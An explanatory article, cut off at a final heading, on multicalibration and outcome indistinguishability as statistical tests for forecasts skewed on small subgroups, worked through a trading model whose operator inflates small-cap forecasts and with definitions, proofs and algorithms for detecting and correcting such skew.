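# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability as defenses against forecasts skewed on chosen subsets

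## How can a forecast be right on average and skewed on one subset?

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are two standards from theoretical computer science for judging probability forecasts. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires that events happen as often as forecast, at every forecast value, within each of a large family of subsets of the cases. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced the second standard, which requires that no test in a chosen family can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities.

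Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability both grew out of worries about fairness. A lender's algorithm might predict repayment well for most applicants but assign the same low number to everyone in a poor district, including those who would have repaid. A forecaster with something to gain can exploit the same weakness. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) describes a financial analyst who earns a commission when clients buy a certain asset, and so has a reason to forecast too favorably for that asset alone.

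### Forecasts, true probabilities and calibration

A predictor, or forecaster, is a rule that estimates the probability of an event from the recorded features of a case, such as a patient, a borrower, or a stock in a given week. The true probability, p*, is the chance of the event given all of those features.

Nobody observes p*, because a stock goes through a given week only once and either beats the market or does not. Dwork and colleagues point out that outcomes alone cannot settle whether events are random at all, since a fully determined world with causes too complex to compute would look the same. An auditor can observe how often the event happens over many cases, so every test has to work with frequencies.

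The weakest test of calibration compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, calls this "mean calibration" and ranks it lowest. Calibration in the usual sense is stricter, requiring that the event happen in a fraction v of the cases that receive forecast v. Jain and Perchet show the difference with a ten-day example in which each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.8. It rained on five of the ten days.

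| Forecaster | Forecast of rain | Days | Days with rain | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Truthful | 0.20 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.40 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Extreme | 1.00 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Extreme | 0.00 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three forecasters averaged 0.50, the frequency of rain, so they all pass the weakest test, which is being right on average. The extreme forecaster is badly calibrated, though. The coarse forecaster is calibrated but tells the public less than the truthful one. A forecaster can therefore withhold information and stay calibrated, which affects what a self-interested one can gain.

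The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It takes the gap at each forecast value, weights it by how often the forecaster uses that value, and adds up the results. With f for the forecast and y = 1 when the event happens:

ECE = Σᵥ P(f = v) × | P(y = 1 given f = v) − v |

The extreme forecaster's ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the other two forecasters' is zero. The zeros are partly luck, because there are so few days. If one more of the truthful forecaster's 0.80 days had stayed dry, that forecaster's ECE would have been 0.1.

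Chance affects measured calibration error even in larger samples. Real models rarely repeat an exact value, so practitioners sort forecasts into bins and compute the gap between forecasts and outcomes in each bin. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the resulting expected calibration error (ECE) falls as the sample grows, even for a model of fixed quality, so an ECE is hard to interpret without the sample size. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, add that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE without further assumptions.

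### Groups and skew

A group is a subset of cases that a rule picks out, such as "small-cap stocks" or "forecasts issued in March". Groups may overlap. The mass of a group is its share of all cases. Forecasts are skewed when they are systematically too high or systematically too low compared with the true probabilities, whatever the cause.

Forecasts can be heavily skewed on a small group without much effect on the overall figures. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a disease predictor that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. Because those patients are a small fraction of the data, their forecasts barely affect the overall error, even though no doctor should rely on the predictor for them.

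The reliability of The Weather Channel's rain forecasts varied from one subset to another. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, recorded the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 US locations over 14 months. Same-day forecasts between 0.4 and 0.9 were reliable. But when the channel gave a 0.2 chance of rain for the same day, which it did 4,930 times, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Reliability also varied by season, with same-day forecasts averaging 8.6 percentage points too high from April to September and 2.9 points too high in the other months.

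Those same-day forecasts were too high overall, so even a crude check would have caught the error. In the warm season, the forecasts for seven days ahead averaged 0.209, very close to the actual rain frequency of 0.205. Yet quoting the season's average every day would have given a very slightly lower squared error.

### A trading model with a stake in small caps

Suppose a trading model issues 100,000 forecasts, each the probability that an asset will beat its benchmark. Of these, 2,000 are for small-cap stocks (shares in companies with low total market value) that the model's operator holds. The model forecasts 0.60 for those 2,000, where the true probability is 0.55, and sets the other 98,000 forecasts about a tenth of a percentage point too low.

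| Group | Forecasts | Mass | Skew, in percentage points | Forecast wins minus expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small caps | 2,000 | 2% | +5 | +100 |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 98% | −0.102 | −100 |
| All | 100,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The small-cap forecasts overstate the expected number of wins by 100 (2,000 × 0.05), and the remaining forecasts understate theirs by 100. The overall bias is zero, so the overall average would not reveal a problem no matter how much data we collected.

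The operator hardly needs the offset. Without it, the small-cap skew would move the overall average by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage point, which is less than the observed frequency typically varies by chance. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent cases with probability p. For p near one half and n = 100,000, it is about 0.16 point. Bickel and Kim counted a forecast as miscalibrated only when the gap exceeded 2.576 standard errors, which here is about 0.41 point, or four times what the skew produces. Assets also tend to rise and fall together, so 100,000 forecasts about them usually contain less information than 100,000 independent ones, and a gap would have to be even larger to be distinguishable from chance.

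Checking calibration at each forecast value does better only if the operator is careless. If the model used 0.60 only for small caps, the gap at 0.60 would be five points. If it also gives 0.60 to 18,000 other assets, the event happens about 59.6% of the time across all 20,000 cases. Nobody would remark on a gap of 0.4 point with a standard error of 0.35. The ECE of the whole set of forecasts can be at most 0.2 point, while a perfectly calibrated model that used ten forecast values 10,000 times each would typically show an estimated ECE of about 0.4 point by chance.

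The skew is clear when the small caps are checked separately. Among 2,000 cases the standard error is 1.1 points, so a gap of five points is more than four standard errors. The skew is hard to see in the overall checks because they average it with 98,000 forecasts that have almost nothing wrong with them. How many forecasts an auditor needs when the group is one of many is a harder question, covered in the discussion of data below.

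### Three causes of the same pattern

In the example the operator shades the forecasts on purpose, which need not be difficult with current models. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available language models equal amounts of good and bad news about each of 427 stocks and asked them to buy or sell. By adding a constant to a single internal unit, without changing the prompt or the trained weights, the researchers could push four of the five models almost all the way from always selling to always buying. They offer this as a control for investors, who may legitimately want a bolder or more cautious model. The adjustment shifts the model's stance on everything at once, and it acts on decisions, not on stated probabilities. To produce the pattern in the example, an operator would have to apply it only to small-cap queries, which presumably takes little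 more than a rule for when to switch it on.

A training objective can produce unintended skew. In *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024) trained models to predict the returns of large US stocks. They trained some to minimize squared prediction error, which corrects each asset's error separately. They trained others on the results of the portfolio built from the predictions, which mixes the errors of different assets according to how their returns move together. The models trained on squared error had errors that fluctuated around zero for every asset, while those trained on portfolio results persistently overestimated the returns of assets in the portfolio and underestimated the returns of those left out.

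The skewed predictions often made more money. On one data set, at one setting for risk aversion, an equal blend of the two objectives reached a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 1.30, against 0.53 for squared error alone. The researchers call the biases "features, not flaws". Part of the reason may be that a portfolio depends on how assets rank against one another. *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that a decision stays optimal as long as the predictions put the best option first, even if the numbers are wrong. These models predict returns rather than probabilities, but training a probability model on trading profit would reward much the same kind of skew.

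Ordinary model error can skew forecasts on one subset. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also presented language models with balanced evidence, ten times for each stock, and scored how one-sided the answers were from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 on the smallest, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.43 and 0.40. Most of the six models showed this pattern to some degree. The researchers interpreted it as a preference for large companies and attributed it to the greater volume of training text about well-known firms. However, their score ignores direction, so it is better evidence that the models gave more consistent answers about large companies than that they favored buying them. All the stocks also came from the S&P 500, so even the smallest quarter consisted of sizable firms. Still, the distortion varied with company size and, as far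 as anyone knows, nobody intended it.

The Weather Channel's low-end forecasts suggest that the cause of a skew can't be identified from the numbers alone. Bickel and Kim suspected the software. The channel's meteorologists edited verbal descriptions of the weather rather than the rain probabilities themselves. When they changed "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example, a program made the smallest adjustment to the underlying figures that would fit the new words. Since any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, the program apparently treated all the low values as nearly equivalent.

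Four years later the statistician Nate Silver gave a commercial explanation of the same excess, in a magazine article that Curry (2012) excerpted in *The weatherman is not a moron*. He wrote that viewers do not mind an unexpected fine day but blame the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. Silver quoted Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, who said that with unbiased rain forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble". Rose had also explained the channel's forecasting process to Bickel and Kim. Both accounts may be partly true, and either is consistent with rain following a 0.2 forecast one time in eighteen.

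Multicalibration, outcome indistinguishability and other outcome-based tests compare forecasts with what happened, so they measure skew but not intent. Two models that issue identical forecasts on identical cases get identical results, even if one operator skewed its forecasts deliberately and the other trained on too little data. An auditor can therefore demand a correction without proving a motive, but needs other evidence, such as the operator's positions or the training records, to accuse anyone of manipulation.

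Chance is another possible explanation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who, after the outcomes are in, finds a set of people who did better than the predictor had forecast. The learning algorithm may have modeled them poorly, or they may have been lucky. With enough subsets to choose from, an auditor can always find one whose forecasts look too low. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore judge the predictor only on groups that somebody could have identified from the data beforehand, and they require it to do well on every such group.

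## What does multicalibration guarantee, and how is it achieved?

Multicalibration guarantees that forecasts are calibrated, within some tolerance, in every group of a chosen family. The groups might include "small caps", "energy stocks" and "small-cap energy stocks that fell last month". Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition that only requires the average forecast in each group to be close to the average outcome.

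### The two definitions

Write p(x) for the forecast in a case with features x and, as before, y for the outcome (1 or 0). A group is a rule g(x) that equals 1 for members and 0 for everything else. The bias on a group is the average error over all cases, with nonmembers counted as zero:

E[ g(x) · (p(x) − y) ]

Forecasts are multiaccurate with tolerance ε if this bias lies between −ε and ε for every group in the family. For the small caps in the trading model, the bias is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

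Multicalibration breaks the bias down by forecast value. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the bias on group g at forecast value v as

B(v, g) = E[ g(x) · 1(p(x) = v) · (p(x) − y) ]

where 1(p(x) = v) equals 1 if the forecast is v and 0 otherwise. Adding up the sizes of these biases over all forecast values gives the group's ECE, weighted by its mass. The multicalibration error is the largest such sum in the family:

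maxᵍ Σᵥ | B(v, g) |

An auditor can estimate all of this without knowing the true probabilities. Among cases with the same features x, the outcomes y average to p*(x), so replacing y with p*(x) would leave every expectation unchanged.

The operator's trick of also giving 0.60 to 18,000 other assets leaves B(0.60, small caps) at 0.001, because those assets are not in the group.

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only on the groups in the family. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which the event is certain for half of the members and impossible for the rest. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone is calibrated on that group. If the family also contains the half for whom the event is certain, the forecaster has to give the two halves different forecasts.

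Multiaccuracy was studied before fairness researchers gave it that name. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that it is equivalent to a condition studied by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan in 2009. The 2009 paper showed that for any function, however complicated, there is a fairly simple one that no test in a given family can distinguish from it.

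### A skew that multiaccuracy misses

Forecasts can be right on average within a group and wrong for every member. In an extreme example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, everyone in a group has a true probability of 1/2, but the predictor predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the others.

A milder version could occur in the trading model. Suppose half of the 2,000 small caps have a true probability of 0.55 and the other half 0.45, and the model exaggerates the difference. A broker who earns a fee on every trade might want this, since more extreme forecasts give clients more reason to buy and sell.

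| Small caps | True probability | Forecast | Skew, in percentage points | Bias B(v, g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +5 | +0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −5 | −0.0005 |
| All 2,000 | 0.50 on average | 0.50 on average | 0 | 0 |

The errors cancel, so a multiaccuracy test on small caps detects no bias, no matter how much data the auditor has. A multicalibration test measures the errors at forecasts of 0.60 and 0.40 separately, which gives a total error of 0.0005 + 0.0005 = 0.001, the same as when the model overstated every small cap by five points.

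*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines conditions between multiaccuracy and full multicalibration. They multiply each error by a weight w that depends on the forecast, and require E[g(x) · w(p(x)) · (y − p(x))] to be close to zero. A constant weight gives multiaccuracy, and weights that each pick out one narrow range of forecasts give full multicalibration. Using just two weights, the constant and the forecast itself, gives degree-2 multicalibration, which is enough to rule out exaggeration.

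The proof is short. If E[g · p · (y − p)] = 0, then E[g · p · p*] = E[g · p²], and expanding a square gives

0 ≤ E[g · (p* − p)²] = E[g · p*²] − E[g · p²]

The average squared forecast in the group therefore cannot exceed the average squared true probability. Since the average forecast also equals the average true probability, the forecasts cannot be more spread out than the true probabilities. The exaggerated small-cap forecasts fail this condition because their average square is 0.26, compared with 0.2525 for the true probabilities.

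A more contrived skew can go undetected when errors at different forecast values cancel out. Suppose a group has equal numbers of forecasts at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and those at 0.3 and 0.7 are two points too high while those at 0.5 are four points too low. The errors add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by the forecasts, because 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 0. Full multicalibration catches this skew because it checks the errors at each forecast value separately.

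### Why the definitions differ

Researchers agree on the idea of multicalibration but measure the error in different ways, so a tolerance of 0.01 can mean very different things.

The ECE version above weights a group's errors by its share of all cases. No forecast can be off by more than 1, so a group whose share is below ε passes whatever its forecasts are. With ε = 0.01, even a group with 2% of cases could have forecasts 50 percentage points too high. Ruling out a skew of five percentage points in that group requires ε below 0.001.

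Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, use a worst-bucket version, which sorts forecasts into buckets and requires the mass-weighted bias to be at most ε in each bucket of each group. Because the limit applies to each bucket separately and not to their sum, a forecaster can exploit it by spreading a skew over many forecast values. If the small caps were spread evenly over 20 buckets, each bucket would have a mass-weighted bias of only 0.00005, although the total would still be 0.001. Haghtalab and colleagues also show how to achieve a stricter version, in which the tolerance shrinks with the square root of the group's mass.

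Casacuberta and colleagues average the bias over all cases that received a given forecast. The small caps are a tenth of the 20,000 assets at 0.60, so their five-point skew counts as 0.005. This gives the operator some reason to forecast 0.60 for more assets, which would dilute the skew. The definition also exempts forecast values that the predictor rarely uses. If there are k values and each exempt value is given to less than a fraction γ of cases, the exemption covers less than kγ of all cases.

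The original definition protects small groups best. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the error within each group and forecast value, so the size of the group does not dilute it. They chose this to prevent manipulation. If errors counted only relative to the whole population, a predictor could use a great many forecast values, each for a handful of people, and satisfy the definition with almost any forecasts. But nobody can estimate a frequency from a handful of people, so they allow the forecaster to fail on a fraction ε of each group. Their learning algorithm also requires every group in the family to make up at least a fraction γ of the population, and its guarantee does not cover smaller groups.

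The table shows how large a skew each version would allow in the 2,000 small caps if they and 18,000 other assets all had a forecast of 0.60. The tolerance is 0.01 throughout.

| Version | Largest small-cap skew that passes |
|---|---|
| ECE weighted by group mass, as in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* | 50 points |
| Worst bucket, as in Haghtalab and colleagues | 50 points |
| Worst bucket, tolerance scaled to the square root of group mass | about 7 points |
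| Average over all cases with the same forecast, as in Casacuberta and colleagues | 10 points |
| Average within the group and forecast value, as in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1 point, with 1% of the group exempt |

The versions of multicalibration differ much less for groups that make up a sizable share of the data than for small groups, where a self-interested forecaster would most likely put a skew. Anyone who relies on a claim of multicalibration should therefore ask which definition it uses, what the tolerance is and how small a group it covers.

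### The algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor always exists, whatever the true probabilities are, by giving an algorithm that builds one. This is not obvious, because the groups overlap and correcting predictions for one group can worsen calibration in another. The algorithm takes as input a group family, a tolerance ε (measured within groups), a bucket width λ, and cases with known outcomes.

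1. Set every forecast to 1/2.
2. Choose a group and a bucket of forecasts, and collect the cases that belong to both. Skip the set if it contains less than a fraction ελ of the group.
3. Compare the average forecast in the set with the frequency of the event.
4. If the gap is small, change nothing. Otherwise shift every forecast in the set by the estimated gap, cutting off at 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a full pass through all groups and buckets produces no change.
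6. Replace each forecast with the average forecast in its bucket.

In step 4, the algorithm always corrects a gap larger than ε, never corrects one smaller than ε/2, and may or may not correct one in between. There are only 1/λ buckets, so the sets skipped in step 2 hold at most a fraction ε of the group in total. Step 6 can move forecasts by up to λ, so the final tolerance is ε + λ.

In step 3, the buckets depend on the current forecasts, which depend on the results of earlier rounds, so nobody can list in advance the sets that the algorithm will check. If the algorithm keeps going back to the same outcomes, it may start fitting their random variation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting what the algorithm learns about the outcomes. It submits its current average as a guess and gets a number back only if the guess is clearly wrong. They also add noise to the answers,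 using methods from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing individual records.

### Why the process stops

Correcting the forecasts for small caps might miscalibrate those for energy stocks, and correcting those might miscalibrate the small-cap forecasts again. To show that the corrections eventually stop, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues track the total squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities, Σ(p* − p)². Nobody can compute this distance because p* is unknown, but the proof relies only on the distance falling with every update and never going below zero.

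Suppose a set contains m cases and the true probabilities exceed the forecasts by ν on average. Shifting every forecast in the set by δ reduces the total squared distance by

2δ · mν − mδ² = m(2δν − δ²)

If the shift δ equals the true gap ν, the reduction is mν². If the estimated gap is off by η, the reduction is m(ν² − η²), which is positive as long as the estimation error is smaller than the gap. Cutting off the shifted forecasts at 0 and 1 never makes the reduction smaller, because the true probabilities lie in that range.

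The number of updates is bounded because each one reduces the distance by at least a fixed amount. The algorithm acts only on gaps of at least ε/2 and estimates them to within ε/4, so each update reduces the distance by at least ε²/16 per case in the set. With N cases in total and groups of mass at least γ, every set contains at least ελγN cases, so each update reduces the distance by at least ε³λγN/16. The distance is at most N at the start, so the algorithm makes at most 16/(ε³λγ) updates. The paper gives this bound as O(1/ε³λγ), or O(1/ε⁴γ) when λ = ε.

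This bound does not depend on the number of groups, but checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number, which becomes a serious problem when there are very many. A simpler version of the algorithm achieves multiaccuracy by correcting only group averages, and needs O(1/ε²γ) updates.

The bound is almost useless as a practical estimate. To guarantee that no five-point skew on small caps survives, ε + λ must be below 0.05, say 0.02 each, and small caps require γ = 0.02. The bound is then five billion updates. It is calculated as if every update made the smallest allowed correction to the smallest allowed set, and with 2,000 small caps that set would contain less than one stock.

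### One update on the trading model

In the original skew, all 2,000 small caps are forecast at 0.60 instead of 0.55. The algorithm can start from these forecasts instead of from 1/2, since the argument about squared distance works for any starting point. When it checks small caps in the bucket around 0.60, it compares their average forecast of 0.60 with how often they beat their benchmark. If 1,100 of the 2,000 did, the frequency is 0.55. The gap of −0.05 is well outside the tolerance, so the algorithm lowers all 2,000 forecasts to 0.55. It doesn't change the forecasts for the 18,000 other assets at 0.60.

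The squared distance on the small caps falls from 2,000 × 0.05² = 5 to zero. If chance produced 1,080 wins, the algorithm would instead lower the forecasts to 0.54, one point below the true probability, and the distance would fall by 2,000 × (0.05² − 0.01²) = 4.8. An error of one point is quite likely, because the win rate over 2,000 outcomes has a standard error of 1.1 points. The proof assumes estimates within half a point (ε/4 for ε = 0.02), so the formal guarantee needs more data than this example contains, even though the update removes almost all of the squared distance.

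Correcting the small caps also leaves the overall average 0.1 point too low, because the operator's offset on the other 98,000 forecasts remains. Fixing one group can therefore disturb another, in this case the group of all assets. The algorithm does not correct the new error because it is far below the tolerance.

If the model had instead exaggerated in both directions, the algorithm would need two updates, one from 0.60 to 0.55 and one from 0.40 to 0.45. The simpler version that checks only group averages would make no updates.

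The finished predictor consists of the starting forecasts plus a list of corrections, such as "if the stock is a small cap and the current forecast is about 0.60, subtract 0.05". The predictor's size depends on how complicated the group rules are and how many updates the algorithm made, not on how complicated the true probabilities are.

### What the repair costs

Some fairness rules require a forecaster to give up accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities, one where it rains on 80% of days and one where it rains on 20%. The true probabilities of rain are 0.8 and 0.2, so forecasting them gives sunny days in the wet city a much higher chance of rain than sunny days in the dry city. A rule requiring equal treatment of sunny days in both cities would rule out these forecasts. Multicalibration never rules out the true probabilities, p*, because they are calibrated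 on every group.

Expected squared error against actual outcomes equals the squared distance to p* plus an amount that no forecaster can remove, so every update that brings the forecasts closer to p* lowers the expected squared error. For the small caps, the total gain is 5 over 100,000 forecasts, or 0.00005 per forecast, on an average squared error of about 0.25, so hardly anyone looking at overall accuracy would notice the repair.

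Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove more generally that, for any set of existing predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has an average squared distance to p* less than 6ε above that of the best one in the set. They also show that when multicalibration changes a predictor's forecasts a lot, it improves them. These bounds are too loose to reassure a trading firm. With ε = 0.02, the first allows an increase of 0.12, but if the true probabilities all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, always forecasting 0.50 gives an average squared distance of at most 0.0025. The step-by-step argument is more convincing because it starts from an existing model and shows that each update helps as long as the estimated gap is reasonably accurate, and that only the rounding in step 6 can do harm.

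These guarantees do not cover the operator's profits. An operator whose skewed forecasts earn more, as those of the return models often did, may have good reason to resist a repair even if it does not reduce accuracy.

### Building, testing and correcting

A forecaster can build multicalibration into a model during training. This requires control over the model's final forecasts, a family of groups, and cases with known outcomes from the population the model will serve. The conference version of the original paper, *Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018), targets "inadvertent or malicious discrimination" introduced in training. But when the forecaster runs the algorithm, it mainly guards against accidents, such as a training objective that inflates some predictions. A forecaster who wants to favor small-cap stocks can leave them out of the family.

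An outsider, such as a regulator or an exchange, can do the calculations for a multicalibration test without the forecaster's help. The tester needs the forecasts, the outcomes, and enough recorded features to tell which cases belong to which group, but not the true probabilities or the model's code or weights. The cases should be representative, and the forecaster should not have used them to tune the model. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, make no assumptions about how the forecaster trained the model, and explicitly allow for a model designed to err on a particular group while looking fair overall. Their audit uses a simple learning algorithm to predict the model's errors from the features of each case. The model passes if the predicted errors have almost no correlation with the real ones, so a pass depends on what the algorithm can find.

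Someone who uses the forecasts can also correct them. Kim and colleagues observe that a company selling predictions may have little incentive to retrain its model, while its clients want accurate results. A client needs everything a tester needs, and must also be able to see each new forecast and adjust it before acting on it. The client does not need the company's permission or access to the model's internals.

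The correction method Multiaccuracy Boost splits the cases into those with forecasts above 1/2 and the rest. It audits each part and the whole, adjusts the forecasts to reduce the largest predictable error, and repeats with fresh data until no audit finds an error above the tolerance. This would catch the exaggerated small-cap forecasts, which multiaccuracy alone can miss, because the errors at 0.60 and 0.40 fall in different parts and can no longer cancel.

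Kim and colleagues tested the method on gender detection from photographs, income prediction and a partly synthetic medical task. Accuracy improved for the minority groups on which the original models did badly. The algorithm didn't need data on group membership because other features that correlated with it were enough. A client might likewise correct a skew on small caps without data on company size, if trading volume or analyst coverage correlates with size.

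They also prove a "do-no-harm" property. If the original model makes few classification errors on a group that the audit can identify, the corrected model cannot make many more. However, their theory assumes that the features of a case fully determine its outcome, which is reasonable for photographs but not for stock prices. A client correcting market forecasts has to distinguish a small skew from a lot of random variation, and a correction learned from last quarter's outcomes helps only if the operator's skew has not changed since.

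## What does outcome indistinguishability add?

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) tests a predictor by comparing real outcomes with outcomes simulated from its forecasts. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program for forecasting five-year survival. The board receives a patient's file with either the real outcome or one drawn at random, using the forecast as the probability of survival. If the board can't tell which kind it has, the outcomes give it no grounds for rejecting the forecasts.

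### The definition and a worked example

Write A for a distinguisher, y for the real outcome of a case with features x, and ỹ for a simulated outcome, which is 1 with probability p(x). A predictor satisfies OI with tolerance ε if every distinguisher in the chosen family meets the condition

| P(A(x, y) = yes) − P(A(x, ỹ) = yes) | ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the distinguisher's advantage. The cases come from the same population either way, so only a difference in the outcomes can produce an advantage.

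For the trading model, an auditor might choose a distinguisher that returns yes when the asset is one of the operator's small caps, the forecast is at least 0.6, and the asset beat its benchmark.

| Outcomes | Share of cases that are the operator's small caps at 0.6 or above | Chance that such an asset wins | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.011 |
| Simulated | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 |

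The advantage is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so this skew passes at any tolerance of 0.001 or more. The fixed threshold also lets an operator avoid detection by forecasting 0.599, which would never trigger a yes. A careful auditor would include similar distinguishers for other forecast values.

OI requires only that real and simulated outcomes produce a yes equally often, whereas a good forecaster wants to pass a calibration test as often as possible. If the yes rate is 1.1% on real outcomes, a rate of 1.2% on simulated outcomes is as wrong as one of 1.0%.

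Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) note in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that no distinguisher's advantage can exceed the average size of the forecast errors. In the trading model that average is 0.002, half from the small caps and half from the tiny offset on everything else. One distinguisher reaches this limit by returning yes for small caps that win and for other assets that lose. Even an auditor who could use every possible distinguisher would therefore need a tolerance below 0.002 to reject the model.

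These numbers are small because the distinguisher sees one case at a time. A distinguisher that saw all 100,000 outcomes together could count the small-cap wins, expecting about 1,100 if the outcomes were real and 1,200 if they were simulated. If it guessed "simulated" whenever the count exceeded 1,150, it would be wrong only about 1% of the time. Dwork and colleagues prove that if every single-case distinguisher has an advantage of at most ε/m, every distinguisher of similar size that sees m cases has an advantage of at most ε. By this rule, limiting the advantage to 0.05 with 100,000 cases requires a single-case tolerance of 0.0000005.

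The choice of distinguishers determines which errors count. Hu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects obstructions with an error rate of 1%. If large obstructions make up less than 1% of cases, the car could miss every one of them. A distinguisher that returns yes when there is a large obstruction and the outcome is 1 would expose a predictor whose probabilities are too low in those cases. They argue that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest distinguisher advantage of 0.01 can be preferable to one with 0.1 for both. Focusing on chosen errors may also reduce the data needed.

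### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues define four versions of OI, which differ in what the distinguishers can learn about the predictor.

| Level | What the distinguisher receives | What an auditor of the trading model could check |
|---|---|---|
| No access | A case and an outcome | Whether small caps win as often as the forecasts imply |
| Sample access | Also the forecast for that case | Whether small caps with a forecast of 0.60 win 60% of the time |
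| Query access | Also forecasts for any other cases, real or invented | Whether forecasts that fall when the company's name is removed are too high |
| Code access | Also the predictor's full program | Whether forecasts that a special rule in the program has raised are too high |

Each level of access includes the more limited ones, because a distinguisher with sample access can ignore the forecast, one with query access (which "Outcome Indistinguishability" calls "oracle access") can request the forecast for the case at hand, and one with code access can run the program.

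### From groups to distinguishers and back

No-access OI is multiaccuracy in a different form. A group g becomes a distinguisher that returns yes if the case is in the group and the event happened. Real outcomes produce a yes with probability E[g(x) · y], and simulated ones with probability E[g(x) · p(x)]. The advantage is the size of E[g(x) · (p(x) − y)], which is the bias that multiaccuracy limits. Dwork and colleagues measure bias within the group, so they divide by the group's mass, which for the small caps gives 0.001/0.02 = 0.05.

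To turn a distinguisher into groups, consider how it would respond to each outcome. Let S₁ contain the cases where it returns yes if the event happens, and S₀ those where it returns yes if the event does not happen. Writing S₁(x) = 1 for members and 0 for other cases, and likewise for S₀, the advantage is

| E[ (p*(x) − p(x)) · (S₁(x) − S₀(x)) ] |

Cases in both groups or in neither add nothing to the advantage, because the distinguisher returns the same answer whatever the outcome. The advantage is at most the bias on S₁ plus the bias on S₀, so multiaccuracy with tolerance ε/2 on these groups guarantees OI with tolerance ε. For the distinguisher that had an advantage of 0.002, S₁ contains the small caps and S₀ contains everything else, and the bias on each is 0.001.

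Sample access corresponds to multicalibration in the same way. For each group and each bucket of forecasts, the matching distinguisher returns yes if the case is in the group, its forecast is in the bucket, and the event happened. Its advantage is the size of B(v, g), the bias at that forecast value. Conversely, each distinguisher yields two groups for each of the m buckets, one per outcome.

Converting between multicalibration and OI loses some precision. Multicalibration within ε/4 guarantees OI within ε, but to guarantee multicalibration within α, the proof requires OI within α²γ/m, where γ is the mass of the smallest group and m is the number of buckets. Ruling out five-point gaps in groups of mass 0.02 with 20 buckets requires a tolerance of 0.0000025, which is 400 times smaller than 0.001. The operator's skew is easier to catch because all the small caps share one forecast, whereas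 the general guarantee must cover buckets that hold as little as α/m of a group.

A distinguisher with sample access can also add up errors in opposite directions instead of letting them cancel. When the trading model exaggerated, it forecast 0.60 for small caps whose true probability was 0.55 and 0.40 for those at 0.45, so the errors canceled in the group average. An auditor could return yes for small caps that win with a forecast above 0.5 and for those that lose with a forecast below 0.5. Real outcomes would produce a yes 1.1% of the time and simulated ones 1.2%, so the advantage is again 0.001.

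Casacuberta and colleagues give an intuition for why multicalibration is stronger than multiaccuracy. Under multicalibration, no test in the family can distinguish the outcomes of cases that share a forecast from flips of a single biased coin. The trading model gave 0.60 to 2,000 small caps and 18,000 other assets. The small caps won 55% of the time and the others slightly more than 60%, so a test for small caps would show that the outcomes did not come from one coin.

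At the no-access and sample-access levels, OI makes tests convenient to write down but doesn't give a stronger guarantee. An auditor can start from any check that seems worth making and convert it into groups that take about as much computing to identify as the check takes to run.

### What queries can test

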